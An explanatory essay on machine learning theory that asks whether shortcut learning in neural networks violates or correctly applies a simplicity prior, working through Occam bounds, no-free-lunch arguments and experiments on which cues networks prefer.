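# Is shortcut learning a failure of the simplicity prior or its correct application?

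## What a shortcut is and what the dispute is about

Shortcut learning is a common outcome of training neural networks. The network answers correctly on data like its training data, but it uses a rule its designers did not intend, and it makes mistakes once the data change. A neural network can be treated here as a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training runs the function on examples, each paired with a correct answer called the label, and adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. The finished weights amount to a rule for getting from inputs to answers, but nobody writes that rule down, and usually nobody knows exactly what it is.

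Suppose every training image shows a red triangle, a green square or a blue ellipse on a black background, labelled 1, 2 and 3 respectively. A rule based on shape and a rule based on colour would both label every training image correctly. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained networks on image sets of this kind and then tested them on mismatched images, where the two rules give different answers. Networks of three quite different designs all went by colour. If the designers wanted shape, they now have a network that is perfect on images like its training images but mislabels a blue triangle as an ellipse.

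The colour rule fits the data perfectly and looks like the simpler of the two, and scientists and statisticians have long recommended choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits. The network may have made a mistake, or it may have done what they recommend and reached a result the designers did not want.

### Four kinds of rule

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which sorts rules into four sets, each inside the one before. The paper illustrates the sets with the toy problem of telling white stars from white moons.

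The widest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones such as "answer 'star' whenever the image contains a white pixel", which fails because moons have white pixels too. A smaller set contains the rules that fit the training images. Some of these overfit, which means they fail on new images from the same source. A still smaller set contains the rules that also work on those new images, or "in distribution". The intended rule is in this set, and it is the only one that still gives the answers its designers want on images from a different source, or "out of distribution". Shortcuts are the rules that work in distribution but fail out of distribution.

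In the toy problem, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the training images, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller than the stars. At least three rules therefore pass the in-distribution test: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels. Geirhos and colleagues trained a standard three-layer, fully connected network, which did very well on new images with the same layout. When they broke the link between location and category, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned location.

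Much of the later argument depends on two remarks they make about this result. The first is that the difference between the shortcut and the intended rule is "not something a neural network can possibly infer from the training data". The second is that which rule counts as intended is "clearly in the eye of the beholder", though people often have firm expectations, and here most would go by shape. A footnote adds that the design of a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image, would have prevented it from taking the location shortcut. So changing the learner can remove a shortcut without changing the data.

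The same pattern appears outside toy problems. Geirhos and colleagues describe networks that recognise cows on grassland but fail to recognise them on a beach. They also describe a network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans partly by identifying which hospital had made the scan, for instance from a metal token in the image. Its performance dropped on scans from new hospitals. They call this a failure to generalise "in the intended direction", because networks do apply their rules to unfamiliar images, sometimes with great confidence (one labels an abstract pattern "guitar").

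On this account, a shortcut is a rule that predicts well on data like the training data but departs from the intended rule elsewhere. A cue is a property of the input, such as colour, texture or location, that can be used to predict the label. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, complain that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut, and list three competing ones: a feature that works in distribution but fails under a shift, a feature whose link with the label is not causal, and a feature that tiny adversarial changes to the input can disrupt.

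It is hard to define a shortcut without referring to the designers' purpose. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the literature, uses photographs of landbirds and waterbirds as its running example. Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, so the background predicts the label. The background is a shortcut if the task is to classify birds by their bodies, but if the task is to classify them by habitat, it is the right cue and the body is the misleading one. Under the survey's definition, even a cue that always agrees with the label can be spurious.

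### Two readings

Infinitely many rules can fit any finite set of examples, so a learner needs some preference among rules beyond fit. The best-known candidate is Occam's razor, the advice to choose the simplest explanation that fits. A simplicity prior turns this advice into a weighting by giving every possible rule a weight before any data arrive, with more weight for simpler rules. People often measure a rule's simplicity by the length of its shortest description. The prior is a standard for choosing rules, whereas a simplicity bias is the observed tendency of trained networks to end up with simple rules, whatever the cause. How closely this tendency matches the standard is an open question.

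On one reading of shortcut learning, the network followed Occam's razor and the data were at fault. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this case with two examples in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*. In the first, a learner must recognise strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s, and it trains on every string of up to four characters. Only two of those strings qualify, 01 and 0011. A rule that lists these two fits all the training data and can be shorter than a rule that checks the pattern, but it rejects every longer string that qualifies. In the second, the intended rule is to check whether two marked points in a network of linked points lie exactly opposite each other on a ring. In the training data, checking whether any path connects them gives the same answers. "The shortcut is not nonsense", they write of this case; it is a simpler rule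 that happens to agree with the training inputs.

If that is right, the learner drew the best inference its data allowed. The formal guarantee behind Occam's razor covers new data from the same source, and the shortcut satisfies it. The obvious remedy is to add some blue triangles to the data, but Yang and colleagues prefer to hide from the learner whatever the intended rule does not need. They accept that the learner applied the simplicity preference properly, but their remedy shows that they do not trust the preference to find the right rule by itself.

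The rival reading is that something in the learner went wrong. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) argues for this reading. In its experiments, a cue other than the shortcut predicts the label perfectly and would continue to do so, yet models trained in the ordinary way still rely on the shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues attribute what a network learns easily not only to the training data but also to the architecture, the optimisation procedure and the loss function, which scores the network's errors during training. They note that the most common loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor.

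Recent work on robots supports part of this. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several robot-control models on two tasks. They filmed each task from its own camera position, so a model could tell the tasks apart by either the instruction or the view. They then gave the models the instruction for one task with the view from the other. Some models often carried out the task that matched the view. Two others never did, although both were much smaller than some of the models that did. All the models had the same training data, so the data alone cannot explain why only some of them took the shortcut.

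This is evidence against blaming only the data, but it does not show that any of the models failed to learn the simplest rule. They were built on different pretrained vision-and-language models, and a rule that requires a small change to one may require a large change to another. Each might have learned the rule that was simplest given its pretraining.

### What "failure" can mean

People who call shortcut learning a failure may be making any of three complaints, and some of the disagreement comes from not distinguishing them.

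One is that the rule disappoints its designers. By definition this is true of every shortcut, and it concerns how well the rule fits their purpose. It also depends on where they go on to use the network. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) shows this with a model that has only two cues. In one setting, the intended cue agrees with the label 77.5% of the time during training and the shortcut cue agrees 90% of the time. With enough data, training yields the shortcut rule. In a new setting where the shortcut cue agrees 85% of the time, that rule is wrong 15% of the time, while the intended rule would be wrong 22.5% of the time. In another where agreement drops to 35%, the shortcut rule is wrong 65% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. The training and the rule are the same in both cases, but the designers have reason to complain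 only in the second.

A different complaint is that the learner failed to meet its own standard. If the standard is "take the simplest rule that fits", the complaint is that training missed a simpler rule that also fits. Testing this requires a measure of simplicity and a comparison of the two rules, but no knowledge of what the designers wanted. The complaint would be correct about the colour network if, say, the shape rule had the shorter description.

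Finally, the complaint may be that simplicity was the wrong standard for the task. The learner did take the simplest rule, but nobody should have expected that rule to be the right one. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) give philosophical support to this complaint in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. They argue that classical learning theory has theorems in favour of simple classes of rules, meaning classes too inflexible to fit just any data. They know of no comparable theorem in favour of simple individual rules, and how simple an individual rule is depends on the language used to describe it. Preferring simple individual rules is therefore a substantive assumption about the problem, which the name "Occam's razor" makes look like a general principle. Their paper is about why networks predict well on new data from the same source, not about shortcuts, but the assumption is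 unlikely to be safer when the new data come from a different source.

These last two complaints are in tension. If training did not select the simplest rule, the bad result is not evidence against preferring simple rules, so anyone who blames the simplicity prior for shortcuts must first show that training followed that prior.

### Full and partial underdetermination

Whether the learner broke its standard also depends on the training data. The shortcut and the intended rule may both fit every training example, which is called full underdetermination. In partial underdetermination, the shortcut fits most of the examples and the intended rule fits more of them, possibly all. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) study the partial kind in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, using handwritten digits whose colour is an easy but less reliable guide to the label than their shape.

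| Case | Shortcut rule | Intended rule | Underdetermination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes (Scimeca and colleagues) | Colour: fits all | Shape: fits all | Full |
| Stars and moons (Geirhos and colleagues) | Location: fits all | Shape: fits all | Full |
| Short strings of 0s and 1s (Yang and colleagues) | List of two strings: fits all | Equal blocks: fits all | Full |
| Robot tasks with their own camera views (Gerigk and colleagues) | View: fits all | Instruction: fits all | Full |
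| Landbirds and waterbirds (Steinmann and colleagues) | Background: fits most | The bird's body: fits more | Partial |
| Coloured digits (Marty and colleagues) | Colour: fits most | Digit shape: fits more | Partial |

Under full underdetermination, no label counts against the shortcut. More data of the same kind do not help, since a million red triangles are as uninformative about blue triangles as ten. Something other than fit has to break the tie. If simplicity breaks it, and colour really is simpler than shape, then the colour network has met that standard, and the remaining question is whether simplicity was a sensible tie-breaker. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found that networks trained identically except for the random seed could score equally well in distribution and behave differently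 elsewhere, so the choice of cue could have been arbitrary. But Scimeca and colleagues repeated their training from ten random starting points and saw nearly the same ranking of cues each time. Some steady preference therefore affects the choice, and simplicity is a plausible explanation.

Under partial underdetermination, the learner has some evidence against the shortcut. A photograph of a landbird in front of water, for example, is evidence against the background rule. A network that sticks to the background must either misclassify that photograph or memorise it as an exception. Whether such errors and exceptions outweigh the added complexity of a rule about birds depends on how many there are, and hence on the size of the dataset, as Marty and colleagues argue. The background rule could be the right choice from a hundred photographs and the wrong one from a hundred thousand. So the charge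 that a learner broke its own standard is much stronger here, though it does not hold for every learner. In a version of Li's model where the intended cue is perfect, training gives the shortcut some weight but the classifier still follows the intended cue.

Other datasets fall under neither heading because the shortcut fits them better than the intended rule does. D'Amour and colleagues cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information missing from the photograph, in which case the most accurate rule for the training data has to use the ink. A preference for simplicity has little to do with this outcome, since a learner optimised only for accuracy would use the ink too.

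## What a simplicity prior guarantees and where the guarantee stops

Whether the simplicity prior is to blame for what the colour network learned depends on what the prior guarantees. The guarantee is a theorem about short rules that fit their data, and its proof is brief enough to show which step doesn't apply to a shortcut.

### From short descriptions to prior weights

A rule can be written as a string of 0s and 1s in a fixed language. Its description length, L, is the number of bits in its shortest description in that language. No description may be the beginning of another, so that a reader always knows where each one ends. Lengths in such a language satisfy the Kraft inequality, which means that 2⁻ᴸ, added up over all rules, comes to at most 1. This limits how many rules can have short descriptions. At most 2²⁰ rules, or about a million, can have descriptions of 20 bits or fewer, because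 each adds at least 2⁻²⁰ to the sum. A language that allows one description to begin another can be fixed by lengthening each description slightly. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), which applies this method to language models, adds 2 log₂ L + 1 bits to each description, so that 200 bits become about 216.

The numbers 2⁻ᴸ are positive and add up to at most 1, so they can serve as prior probabilities. This is the usual simplicity prior, in which each extra bit of description halves a rule's weight. Conversely, a rule with prior probability P can be given a description of −log₂ P bits, rounded up. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that any prior is therefore a simplicity bias in some language.

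With such a prior, the minimum description length (MDL) learner picks the shortest rule that fits every training example. When no rule fits them all, the learner must also count the bits needed to encode the exceptions, but the bound below needs only the simpler case.

### The Occam bound

Suppose the lengths are fixed before anyone sees the data, and the n training examples are independent draws from a single source. Choose a small probability δ for the risk of an unlucky sample. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all n examples satisfies

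error ≤ (L × ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

where "error" is the probability of a wrong answer on a new example from the same source. Yang and colleagues give the standard proof.

A single bad rule is unlikely to fit a large sample by luck. If its error is p, it gets one random example right with probability 1 − p and n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e⁻ⁿᵖ. A rule that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of classifying 100 examples without a mistake, but only a 0.004% chance with 1,000.

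A learner chooses among many rules, though, and if enough of them are bad, one will probably fit the sample by chance. The proof therefore divides the total risk δ among the rules according to their prior weights, so that a rule of length L receives δ × 2⁻ᴸ. Each rule then gets its own error threshold t, set so that e⁻ⁿᵗ equals its share of the risk. Solving for t gives the right-hand side of the bound. A rule whose error is above its threshold fits the sample with probability at most δ × 2⁻ᴸ. By the Kraft inequality, these probabilities add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ, no rule with an error above its threshold fits the sample.

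Longer rules get a weaker guarantee because they receive a smaller share of the allowed probability of failure. If the intended rule fits the data, the MDL learner chooses a rule that is no longer than the intended one, so the chosen rule's guarantee is at least as good.

This also explains why a very flexible learner need not do badly. Yang and colleagues note that making a finite class of rules a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the length term, provided the larger class still contains a good rule. They add that two learners with similar bounds may choose rules that disagree outside the training distribution.

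### Colour against shape

Suppose that, in some language, the colour rule from the earlier example takes 20 bits and the shape rule takes 200. These figures are only for illustration. With 10,000 training images and δ = 0.05, the bounds are:

- colour: (20 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 10,000 ≈ 0.17%
- shape: (200 × 0.693 + 3.0) / 10,000 ≈ 1.4%

So the shortcut has the stronger guarantee, and the shape rule would need about 84,000 images to match it. Both guarantees are upper limits on error. If colour and shape always agree in the source, both rules have a true error of zero there, but the sample puts a tighter limit on the colour rule's error. Someone who only wants to label more images of the same kind has no reason to object to the colour rule.

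The same lengths give prior odds of 2¹⁸⁰ to 1, or about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ to 1, in favour of colour. Bayes' rule updates these odds by comparing the probabilities that the two rules gave to each observed label. Both rules give probability 1 to the label 1 for a red triangle, so the odds don't change however many such images there are. If the labels are free of noise, the colour rule gives probability zero to the correct label for a blue triangle, so a single such image reduces the odds in favour of colour to zero. If 1% of the labels were wrong at random, overturning the odds would take about two dozen correctly labelled blue triangles.

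This prior can therefore make a learner almost certain of the colour rule without any evidence favouring it over the shape rule.

### Beyond the training source

The bound limits error only on images from the source that supplied the training images. If that source never produces a blue triangle, a rule's answer to blue triangles does not affect p. The colour rule can therefore be wrong on every mismatched image and still be certain to fit the training sample. The first step of the proof relies on bad rules tending to make mistakes on the sample, so it does not apply to these mistakes, and changing the prior would not help.

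Rare counterexamples are much less of a problem than absent ones. If one image in a thousand were mismatched, the chance of seeing no mismatches in 10,000 images would be about 1 in 22,000, and the MDL learner would almost certainly have to drop the colour rule.

One guarantee makes no assumption about the source, but it requires the correct labels to keep arriving. Ebtekar and colleagues describe a predictor that averages the predictions of all the rules, weighted by the prior, and updates the weights after each outcome. They measure its loss in bits, so that giving the true outcome a probability of 2⁻ᵏ adds k bits. On any sequence of data, even one chosen by an adversary, its total loss exceeds that of any particular rule by at most log₂(1/w) bits, where w is that rule's prior weight. In the example, the predictor would lose at most 200 bits more than the shape rule, even if mismatched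 images started arriving after 10,000 matched ones. But if colour and shape were the only rules, about 180 of those bits would come from the first mismatched image, where the predictor would be almost certain of the wrong answer. The correct label would then allow it to recover, whereas a network that has finished training receives no such correction.

### Shortcuts as shorter rules

Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fits every training example and is shorter than the intended rule, so an MDL learner will never choose the intended rule when a shortcut is available. In their string example, the shortcut is a list of two strings, and the intended rule is a check for equal blocks. The list can be the shorter rule only because the training strings are short. It grows as longer strings are added to the data, while the check stays the same length. Because the definition requires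 a shortcut to be shorter than the intended rule, it can't be used to determine whether the shortcuts that networks take in practice are shorter.

The paper is mainly about language models that solve problems in written steps. A chain-of-thought model reads everything it has written so far. A recursive model starts a new context for each subproblem, reads only that context, and returns only the answer. The answer to a subproblem should depend only on what is in that context, so anything else the chain-of-thought model can read is irrelevant.

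The theorem covers a model that can read the full text and has found a rule that fits the training data. If this rule is shorter than the shortest page-only rule that also fits, it must depend on irrelevant context. Otherwise, it would give the same correct answers when shown only the page, so it would be a page-only rule that fits and is shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible. So for at least one subproblem from the training data, the rule answers correctly within the full text but differently when the subproblem appears alone.

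The failure therefore occurs on familiar material, but Yang and colleagues note that the gap in length cannot arise if the training data also include each subproblem on its own. This resembles adding blue triangles to the images. For a rule that uses only the page and fits the training data, they prove only that it stays correct wherever a page from training reappears. It may still differ from the intended rule, because a page can contain misleading cues of its own.

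To test the idea, they trained both kinds of model to evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit of each result. Both used the same six-layer network and the same pool of expressions. On new expressions from the same source as the training data, the recursive model needed fewer examples to do well, but the chain-of-thought model caught up, as expected from the bound. They then trained only on expressions whose written working took fewer than 595 tokens (the units of text a language model processes) and tested on longer ones.

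| Length of working, as a multiple of the training limit | Recursive model | Chain-of-thought model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.0 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1.0 to 1.25 | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2.0 | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2.5 to 3.0 | 95.7% | 6.2% |
| Over 5.0 | 76.4% | 9.7% |

Guessing a digit at random would score 10%, so by twice the training length the chain-of-thought model did little better than chance. The recursive model declined mainly on the longest expressions, where some individual pages were longer than any it had seen in training.

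These errors could have had other causes, such as a general difficulty with long texts, so Yang and colleagues planted shortcuts. In one experiment, a value from deep inside the working always equalled the final answer during training but not during testing. The chain-of-thought model gave that value as its answer in 92.7% of test cases and was right in only 7.0%. The recursive model, which had no access to the value, was right in 87.3%. Across six such experiments, the chain-of-thought model followed the planted shortcut between 69.7% and 99.3% of the time.

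The experiments are good evidence that the model used irrelevant context when it could, but weaker evidence that it did so because the resulting rule was shorter, since they measured accuracy and use of the cue, not description length. One result suggests that the planted rule was easier to learn. When the cue was a hidden intermediate number, the chain-of-thought model reached 99.7% accuracy on the training distribution, while the recursive model, which had to do the calculation, reached 90.3%.

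### When the prior is calibrated

The Occam bound holds for any weights fixed in advance. If someone chose, before seeing the data, a language in which shape took 20 bits and colour took 200, the two bounds would swap. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, quotes a standard textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David on this point: "there is no inherent generalizability difference between hypotheses".

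A poor choice of weights makes the bound looser but never false. In a decision tree example from the lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), giving some trees extra weight tightens the bound if that weight reflects the true distribution of the data, and may loosen it otherwise. Similarly, according to *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), the complexity term should be small when the rules that fit the data are also likely under the prior.

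The odds of 2¹⁸⁰ to 1 need a much stronger assumption than the bound does. They are calibrated only if tasks tend to be simple in the prior's own language to the degree its weights imply, so that colour is the intended rule 2¹⁸⁰ times as often as shape. This is very unlikely to be true of tasks designed by people who collect pictures of triangles, squares and ellipses. A learner can therefore have a valid bound on its in-distribution error and still be far too confident about which rule its designers meant.

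### The no-free-lunch objection

A more radical objection, based on the no-free-lunch theorems, is that no prior has a better claim than any other. The simplest version uses counting. Ebtekar and colleagues show that if a function has n possible inputs and k possible outputs, and a learner has seen the outputs for m of the inputs, then kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit what it has seen. For any unseen input, the same number of these functions give each possible output.

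With three shapes and three colours there are nine kinds of image, and the training data in the running example contain three of them. That leaves six unseen kinds, so 3⁶ = 729 rules fit the data. For a blue triangle, 243 of these rules output 1, 243 output 2 and 243 output 3. All 729, including the colour rule and the shape rule, fit the training data equally well.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) describes someone who tries to predict on each of three mornings whether the breakfast oats will be tasty. There are 8 possible histories and 128 prediction methods. Each method is right on all three mornings in exactly one history and wrong on all three in exactly one other. Averaged over the 8 histories, each method is wrong half the time. Some people conclude from results like this that all learning algorithms are equally good.

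Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion because the average treats every history as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Someone who starts with equal belief in all 729 rules will still have no idea what to call a blue triangle after a million training images. In their view, the theorems do establish that every method that takes in only data must have some built-in bias.

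Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a learner cannot get the bias from experience alone, by noting which kinds of rule turned out to be right in earlier tasks. Predicting the next task from past ones is also a learning problem, so the same counting applies. However many tasks a learner has seen, every possible next task remains consistent with them. They propose favouring accessible rules, meaning those that a short program can produce using all the information already at hand. This changes what counts as short, but it is still a bias that the data alone did not supply.

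### Whether real tasks are simple

In the best-known empirical reply, *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues accept the theorems but argue that real tasks look nothing like random draws from all possible tasks. Their measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program in a fixed language that produces the data. Almost all randomly generated datasets are incompressible, meaning no program much shorter than the data can produce them. Goldblum and colleagues prove that, given enough randomly labeled examples, no classifier of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing.

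By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues could compress the real labels in most of the datasets they tried. They stored a trained network and any corrections its predictions needed, which took far fewer bits than storing the labels directly. Networks also seem to prefer simple data. Goldblum and colleagues took tables from tasks such as predicting clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images, and trained image-recognition networks on them. Although the tables had no spatial structure, the networks did well enough for an Occam-type bound to account for most of their accuracy. The language model GPT-3 favoured simple number sequences, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

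This is a good answer to the claim that every bias is as good as any other, but it helps much less in choosing between colour and shape. Listing 10,000 labels of three kinds takes about 15,850 bits, and either rule reproduces all of them in 200 bits or fewer, so both belong to the tiny minority of highly compressible labellings. Evidence that real tasks fall within that minority supports preferring either rule to a random labelling, but it does not support odds of 2¹⁸⁰ for one rule over the other. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems on which a learner generalises poorly and out-of-distribution samples on which a trained model fails, and their argument is about the former.

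Why real data should be simple is a separate question, and Sterkenburg and colleagues consider two answers. One is that the world itself is simple, which they regard as too strong a metaphysical assumption to explain much. The other is that people make data simple through the way they collect, sort and standardise them. If the second answer is right, the prior is harder to defend, because the same process can create shortcuts. For example, the metal token in the hospital X-rays was a simple, reliable pattern that came from how the hospital made its scans.

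### What learning theory justifies

Learning theory contains an argument for simplicity that does not depend on the world being simple. Sterkenburg (2023) sets out its core in an earlier paper, also titled *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*. The argument concerns classes of rules, and a class is simple if it has a low VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that its rules can label in every possible way. With a simple class, a rule's error on a large enough sample is probably close to its true error, whatever the source of the data. If the VC dimension is infinite, no such guarantee is possible. So anyone who wants the guarantee has a reason to keep the class simple.

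A class can have a short formula and a high VC dimension. The family of sine curves, for example, has only one adjustable number, but its VC dimension is infinite. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) objects to Sterkenburg's argument on the grounds that "simplicity" is a rather vague word. VC dimension gives the word an exact meaning, at least for classes, but it does not favour the colour rule. A class containing only the shape rule is exactly as simple as one containing only the colour rule, so the core argument gives no reason to prefer either.

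Sterkenburg's 2026 paper extends the argument to learners that arrange their rules in a sequence of increasingly complex classes and accept a worse fit in exchange for a simpler class. The philosopher John Norton has argued that such preferences are only stand-ins for background facts, and work only where those facts hold. Sterkenburg replies that the preference can be a sensible strategy even for someone who doubts that the ordering matches the world. The guarantee is much stronger if a good rule happens to appear early in the sequence, and otherwise only slightly weaker than it would have been with no ordering.

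In the running example, this bet lowers the bound for a favoured rule far more than it raises the bound for the others. Suppose a learner gives 2²⁰⁰ rules equal weight, so that each takes 200 bits and has a bound of 1.416%. It then reserves half of the total weight for a few rules, including the colour rule, which now takes 20 bits. The colour rule's bound falls to 0.17%. The other rules now take 201 bits each, and their bound rises to 1.423%.

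Sterkenburg also argues that when bad luck leaves a learner with a guarantee too weak to be useful, the designers can normally tell. Either the chosen rule makes many errors on the training data, or the learner had to go far down the sequence to find a rule that fits. The designers can then conclude that their ordering was a poor match for the problem and start again.

Sterkenburg limits the argument to a stable source of data, and shortcuts show why the limit is needed. The colour rule comes early in the sequence and makes no errors on the training images or on new images from the same source, so the designers get no warning. If mismatched images arrive later, the rule gets every one of them wrong, and bad luck then does much more harm than a change of seven thousandths of a percentage point in a bound.

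## Whether networks choose the cue with the shortest description

A network that picks colour over shape has followed a simplicity prior only if the colour rule has the shorter description and training tends to select short rules. Training data in which colour and shape predict the labels equally well (full underdetermination) give the cleanest test of both conditions, because the network cannot have picked either cue for its accuracy.

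### Random weights and simple functions

Many different settings of a network's weights give the same function. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, asked how often each function would come up if someone drew the weights at random. They argue that the answer obeys

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where P(f) is the probability that random weights yield the function f, and K(f) is an estimate of the function's description length. The constants a and b depend on the network's design but not on f. If a is 1, ten extra bits of description lower the ceiling on a function's probability about a thousandfold.

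The bound rests on the same link between probabilities and description lengths as the simplicity prior. Someone who knows the network's design can, in principle, work out the probability of every function, and can then describe a function of probability P in about −log₂ P bits. If the design takes few bits to describe, any function that comes up often must have a short description, but a function with a short description can still be rare. Valle Pérez and colleagues also concede that the argument shows only what form a bias would take, and they needed experiments to find out whether networks are biased at all.

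Their main experiment used a small network with seven binary inputs and one binary output. This gives 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. When the weights were drawn at random, some functions appeared repeatedly, and the frequent ones all had low complexity. If every function were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. The researchers estimated complexity by writing out each function's 128 outputs as a string and applying a Lempel-Ziv measure, which uses the same idea as file compression. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest logical formula for the function, gave similar results, though they differed on which functions counted as regular. A convolutional network labelling 1,000 small photographs showed the same pattern.

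### Separating the prior from the data

Instead of drawing weights at random, training usually uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on small batches of examples. Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that SGD picks roughly evenly from all the weight settings that fit the training data. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on the same seven-input functions in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*. They also wanted to fix a weakness in the earlier work. Nobody had been able to change the bias towards simplicity by much, so some other property of the networks might have explained their good predictions.

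They found a type of network in which the spread of the random starting weights controls the bias toward simple functions. The bias is strong at a spread of 1 and weaker at 8. Even at 8, they estimated that the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity, so complex functions can be more probable in total even when each one is very improbable. At a spread of 1, the two effects nearly cancelled, and random weights produced simple and complex functions about equally often. At 8, they produced mostly complex ones.

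Mingard and colleagues then trained both networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. When the target function was simple, the strongly biased network did much better on the other 64 inputs than the weakly biased one. A learner that chose randomly among the fitting functions did no better than chance. Both networks did badly on very complex targets.

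They used Bayes' rule to separate the network's contribution from the data's. They estimated the prior by drawing random weights 100 million times, without training data. The data enter through the likelihood, the chance that a function fits the whole training set. As in the proof of the Occam bound, this chance depends only on the function's error rate and the number of examples. They multiplied prior and likelihood at each level of complexity and compared the result with the functions SGD found from 1,000 different starting points and training sets. The product predicted the complexity of the learned functions well for both networks and for several targets and training set sizes.

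This matters for shortcuts because when two rules fit the training data equally well, only the prior can favour one over the other. If training on images works as it did in these experiments, the odds of learning colour instead of shape are the odds that random weights would produce the colour rule instead of the shape rule. The strongly biased network even learned something like a shortcut: the function it learned most often was typically simpler than the target, matching it on all 64 training inputs but not on some of the rest.

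The experiments are convincing for small functions. For handwritten digits and photographs, Mingard and colleagues showed that a wider spread of starting weights made random networks more complex and trained ones less accurate, but they could not compute the likelihoods because the systems were too large. They set out to explain why large networks generalise at all, and they accept that SGD may add other biases, which could matter a good deal in today's large models. The choice between two cues that both fit the training data might well depend on such a secondary bias.

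### Colour, scale, shape and orientation

In the full version of their coloured-shapes experiment, Scimeca and colleagues used four cues (colour, shape, scale and orientation), each with three values, that varied together in training. The object's position varied freely. They call these matched images "diagonal" because they would lie on the diagonal of a grid of colours against shapes. After training, they tested each network on all the combinations, including the off-diagonal ones, and scored its answers against each cue. A network that uses only colour scores 100% against the colour labels and 33.3% against the labels for each other cue, which match colour in a third of the combinations.

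A fully connected network and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and relates them to one another, both relied almost entirely on colour. ResNet20, a convolutional network, also relied mainly on colour but made some use of scale, then shape, then orientation. When the researchers removed colour from the set of cues, scale became the main cue.

To test whether the favoured cue was also the simplest, they defined a cue's complexity as that of the simplest function that labels images by it with almost no errors. No procedure can compute this exactly, so they trained ResNet20s of different widths on each cue and recorded how many weights a network needed to bring its training error below 1%.

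They also measured how strongly training pulls a network towards each cue. They trained a network to follow one cue, using images in which the cues varied independently. Then they shifted its weights by a random amount and trained it again for 50 passes through the diagonal images. A cue has a larger "basin of attraction" if the network still returns to it after a larger shift.

| Cue | Weights needed | Rank in ResNet20's preferences | Rank by basin size |
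|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | about 1,200 | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | about 4,600 | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | about 17,600 | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | over 273,000 | 4 | 4 |

Networks that followed colour returned to it even after large shifts, while those that followed another cue gradually switched to colour as the shifts grew. Scimeca and colleagues also traced paths through weight space from a colour network to an orientation network, keeping to networks that fitted the diagonal images. The networks followed colour along nearly the whole path and switched to orientation only near its end. They conclude that colour solutions are far more abundant than the others, as we would expect from the bound on P(f).

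The ranking by weights matches the ranking by preference exactly, which is encouraging, but a random ordering of the four cues would match one time in 24. In the main experiment, only the ResNet20 results give an order for the cues below first place, because the other two designs used hardly anything except colour.

The basin sizes fit the explanation less well, since shape ranks ahead of scale even though shape needed almost four times as many weights. One pair out of order doesn't refute the explanation, partly because basin size is a distance and so only a rough guide to abundance, which depends on volume. In a space of 1,000 weights, a ball that is 1% wider has about 21,000 times the volume, so a small error in the distances could reverse the order of the volumes.

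The same paper reports an experiment on photographs of faces, with ethnicity, gender and age as the cues. All three network designs relied most on ethnicity and least on age. But none of the three cues accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on the diagonal images, so the networks were probably also using something nobody had labelled. Scimeca and colleagues describe ethnicity as a simple cue, but they estimated complexity only for the drawn shapes, so the only evidence that ethnicity is simple is the networks' preference for it.

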